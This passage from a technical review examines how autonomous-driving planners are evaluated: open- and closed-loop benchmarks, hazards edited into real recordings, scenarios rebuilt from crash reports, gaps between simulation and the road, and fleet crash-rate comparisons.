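Replaying recorded paths keeps the traffic realistic only while the tested car behaves much like the original one. If it brakes earlier, the vehicle behind may hit it, because that vehicle follows its recorded path and cannot react. *AETHER* (2026) reports that replay tests systematically count collisions caused by the simulation as planner errors. Simulated traffic that reacts to the tested car avoids this problem but may behave unrealistically.

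### Whether a good rank predicts good driving

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published open-loop scores with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Bench2Drive multiplies the percentage of a route completed by a penalty for each mistake, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 42.

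For seven planners, distance from the recorded path hardly predicted the driving score. UniAD had the smallest distance, 0.73 m, but the second-lowest driving score. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller distance always went with a higher score. The figures in their table give a weaker correlation, −0.14.

NAVSIM's score, which checks for collisions and progress, did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners:

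| Planner | NAVSIM | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 |

There is good evidence that NAVSIM can separate weak planners from strong ones. It is less useful for comparing the strongest planners, because the correlation among the best five is only 0.6. Bench2Drive scores also vary by about five points when the same planner is retested, so the order of the best two is uncertain.

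SafeDrive came first on NAVSIM's measures of collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the fifth place to penalties for driving too slowly, but they also say that the driving score used in this comparison leaves those penalties out, so the cause is unclear. Progress along the route predicted closed-loop performance better than avoiding collisions did (0.83 against 0.45), partly because all eight planners scored at least 97.8% on avoiding collisions.

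This comparison is between two benchmarks, so it shows that scores on one partly predict scores on the other, but not how well either predicts driving on a road.

### Hazards added to real recordings

Researchers can edit a rare event into a recording of a real street instead of simulating the whole scene. For ExceptionDrive, Luo and colleagues defined 21 kinds of hazard and considered each one for 850 nuScenes scenes. A model that processes images and text classified 3,446 of the 17,850 combinations as suitable, and 3,181 of the edited scenes passed its quality review.

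Each planner receives the original and edited images with the same navigation command and the same data on the car's motion, so any change in its path should come from the hazard. This makes the test useful for assessing planners that rely heavily on the car's motion, an approach that was enough to do well on nuScenes.

The human driver's path may run through the added hazard, so Luo and colleagues don't use that path as a reference. They score the planned path by its distance from the hazard. A path that enters the hazard area gets 0, one that keeps the required distance gets 1, and one that keeps half that distance gets 0.5. The table shows five of the seven planners.

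| Planner | Paths entering the hazard area | Clearance score | Average change in path |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1% | 21.0% | 1.57 m |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.9% | 19.6% | 2.20 m |
| VAD | 80.3% | 13.9% | 1.68 m |
| OmniDrive | 83.4% | 9.5% | 1.40 m |
| DrivoR | 92.1% | 4.9% | 1.25 m |

The planners responded to the edits, but usually too little or in the wrong direction. ST-P3, from 2022, did best and DrivoR, from 2026, did worst, so newer planners were not necessarily better. When ST-P3 avoided the hazard area, it nearly always kept the required distance, while OmniDrive received only 57% of the available credit in such cases.

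The published results don't show how often the planners' original paths crossed the same areas, which would help distinguish weak reactions from no reaction. Edited scenes also keep many limits of the source recordings. Editing can put a collapsed road surface in front of a car, but it can't turn a slow drive through Boston into one at motorway speed. Only 3.6% of the test concerns signals and traffic rules, because few nuScenes scenes had a suitable layout.

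### Scenarios rebuilt from collision reports

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) takes some of its rare cases from real crashes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles publishes reports of collisions involving autonomous vehicles. A language model turned summaries of these reports into 27 short programs that run in a simulator, and people usually made minor corrections. Each program specifies ranges for quantities such as speed and braking force, so it can produce many versions of the same event.

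The benchmark also has 200 common scenarios. The team chose them from thousands of combinations of manoeuvres and positions by repeatedly adding the one least like those already selected.

The benchmark scores driving against 19 rules ranked by priority. Each rule has a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules that rank below it. In the paper's four-rule example, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. A car that breaks the first rule by colliding and also breaks one of the last two rules has an error of 9 out of 14, or 0.64. People compared a set of driving paths in pairs, and the benchmark's ranking matched the majority preference for 81% of the pairs. The median individual agreed with the majority for 84%.

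Chang and colleagues tested a rule-based program that follows a given path and a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning:

| Scenarios | Agent | Runs with a broken rule | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | Rule-based | 76.6% | 0.127 |
| Common, vehicles only | Learned | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians or cyclists | Rule-based | 86.4% | 0.124 |
| Common, with pedestrians or cyclists | Learned | 97.7% | 0.161 |
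| Near-accident, vehicles only | Rule-based | 99.3% | 0.470 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Learned | 96.5% | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Rule-based | 98.0% | 0.265 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Learned | 92.7% | 0.105 |

The rules also cover comfort and staying near the centre of the lane, so the percentages are not crash rates. The average errors are more informative. Compared with the common scenarios, the rule-based agent did much worse in the near-accident ones, but the learned agent did better in those with pedestrians or cyclists. An event that caused a crash for one system may be easy for another.

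These results can't serve as f_s in the failure-rate formula either. A search program chose the speeds and other values for each run, using earlier results to look for more violations, so the runs overrepresent the worst versions of each event.

Closed-loop testing can produce different versions of the same encounter, while a single recording contains only one. In one scenario, the tested car drives straight through an intersection while an oncoming car turns left. It failed to yield and crashed in one run, and in another it avoided the crash but swerved off the road.

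### The gap between simulation and the road

A simulator can mislead in two ways, which Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call false confidence and false alarms in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. False confidence occurs when a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, and a false alarm occurs when it fails in simulation but passes in reality.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports both simulated tests and track tests with a full-size car. The team built a digital copy of a Californian test track and simulated a right turn in which a pedestrian hesitates while crossing. Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% were unsafe. The team then repeated seven of the tests on the real track, in 23 runs with a pedestrian dummy.

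| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5, including a collision |
| Safe | 15 | 1 |

Simulation was clearly useful for finding dangerous cases. But there were only 15 runs, and even if they were independent, one failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28%. The failure was also serious. The car's centre stayed 5.85 m from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 m on the track. When the team repeated another test on the track, the minimum distance varied between 3.4 and 14.4 m, so there is no single track result to compare a simulation with.

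Simulators can also give different verdicts on the same scenario. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a simple simulator and a detailed one. The verdicts matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another, but mostly because the car passed in both. Only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both. Of the scenarios that failed in one simulator, between 6.5% and 25.4% also failed in the other, depending on the driving system and which simulator's failures were used as the base. The paper is inconsistent about whether the simple simulator mainly missed failures or raised false alarms. Either way, a high overall agreement rate is weak evidence that a simulator finds the right failures.

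Few studies trace how a difference between simulation and reality affects a test result. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap, looking for four types of measure, which were sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. They found that 61 studies used more than one type and three used all four. More realistic images may leave a car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure when the car only just stops in time. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend testing the same system in matching simulated and physical scenarios and reporting all four combinations of pass and fail, as the track experiment allows.

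*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared simulation, two mixed set-ups and physical driving using a small indoor vehicle. It identified conditions in which failures did not carry over between them. Small vehicles make such comparisons cheaper and safer, but the results may not apply to a full-size car.

### Crash rates of driverless fleets

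A deployed fleet encounters situations in their real proportions and faces the consequences of its decisions. Its record therefore provides a direct measure of the overall failure rate, at least where it operates. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied Waymo's cars and reported that they crash less often than human drivers (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*).

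Driverless mileage has grown greatly since the RAND report. According to IIHS, Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles without a driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. At the human rates in the RAND table, 20.9 million miles would result in about 40 reported crashes, 16 reported injuries and 0.2 deaths. A year of driving in one city is therefore enough to detect a large difference in crashes, but it provides almost no evidence about deaths.

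Comparing automated cars with human drivers is difficult for other reasons. American companies must report their automated cars' crashes but not their mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, and IIHS says nobody can calculate other companies' crash rates without such figures. Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported. RAND put the human rate at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles but estimated the true number at 382. A fleet with 300 crashes over that distance would have a crash rate 58% above the first figure but 21% below the second. The IIHS researchers had to adjust for differences between crash reports for automated cars and those for human drivers before comparing the rates.

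Even a well-adjusted crash rate describes only one company's cars, on the streets and in the weather where the company chose to run them, over a period in which the software probably changed. Researchers can't use it to determine which of two unreleased planners is better, or whether Waymo's cars would do equally well in a snowy city. A benchmark with enough scenes of fallen cyclists can show that a new version handles them worse before it reaches the road, while the fleet's crash rate would show this only after people had been hurt.
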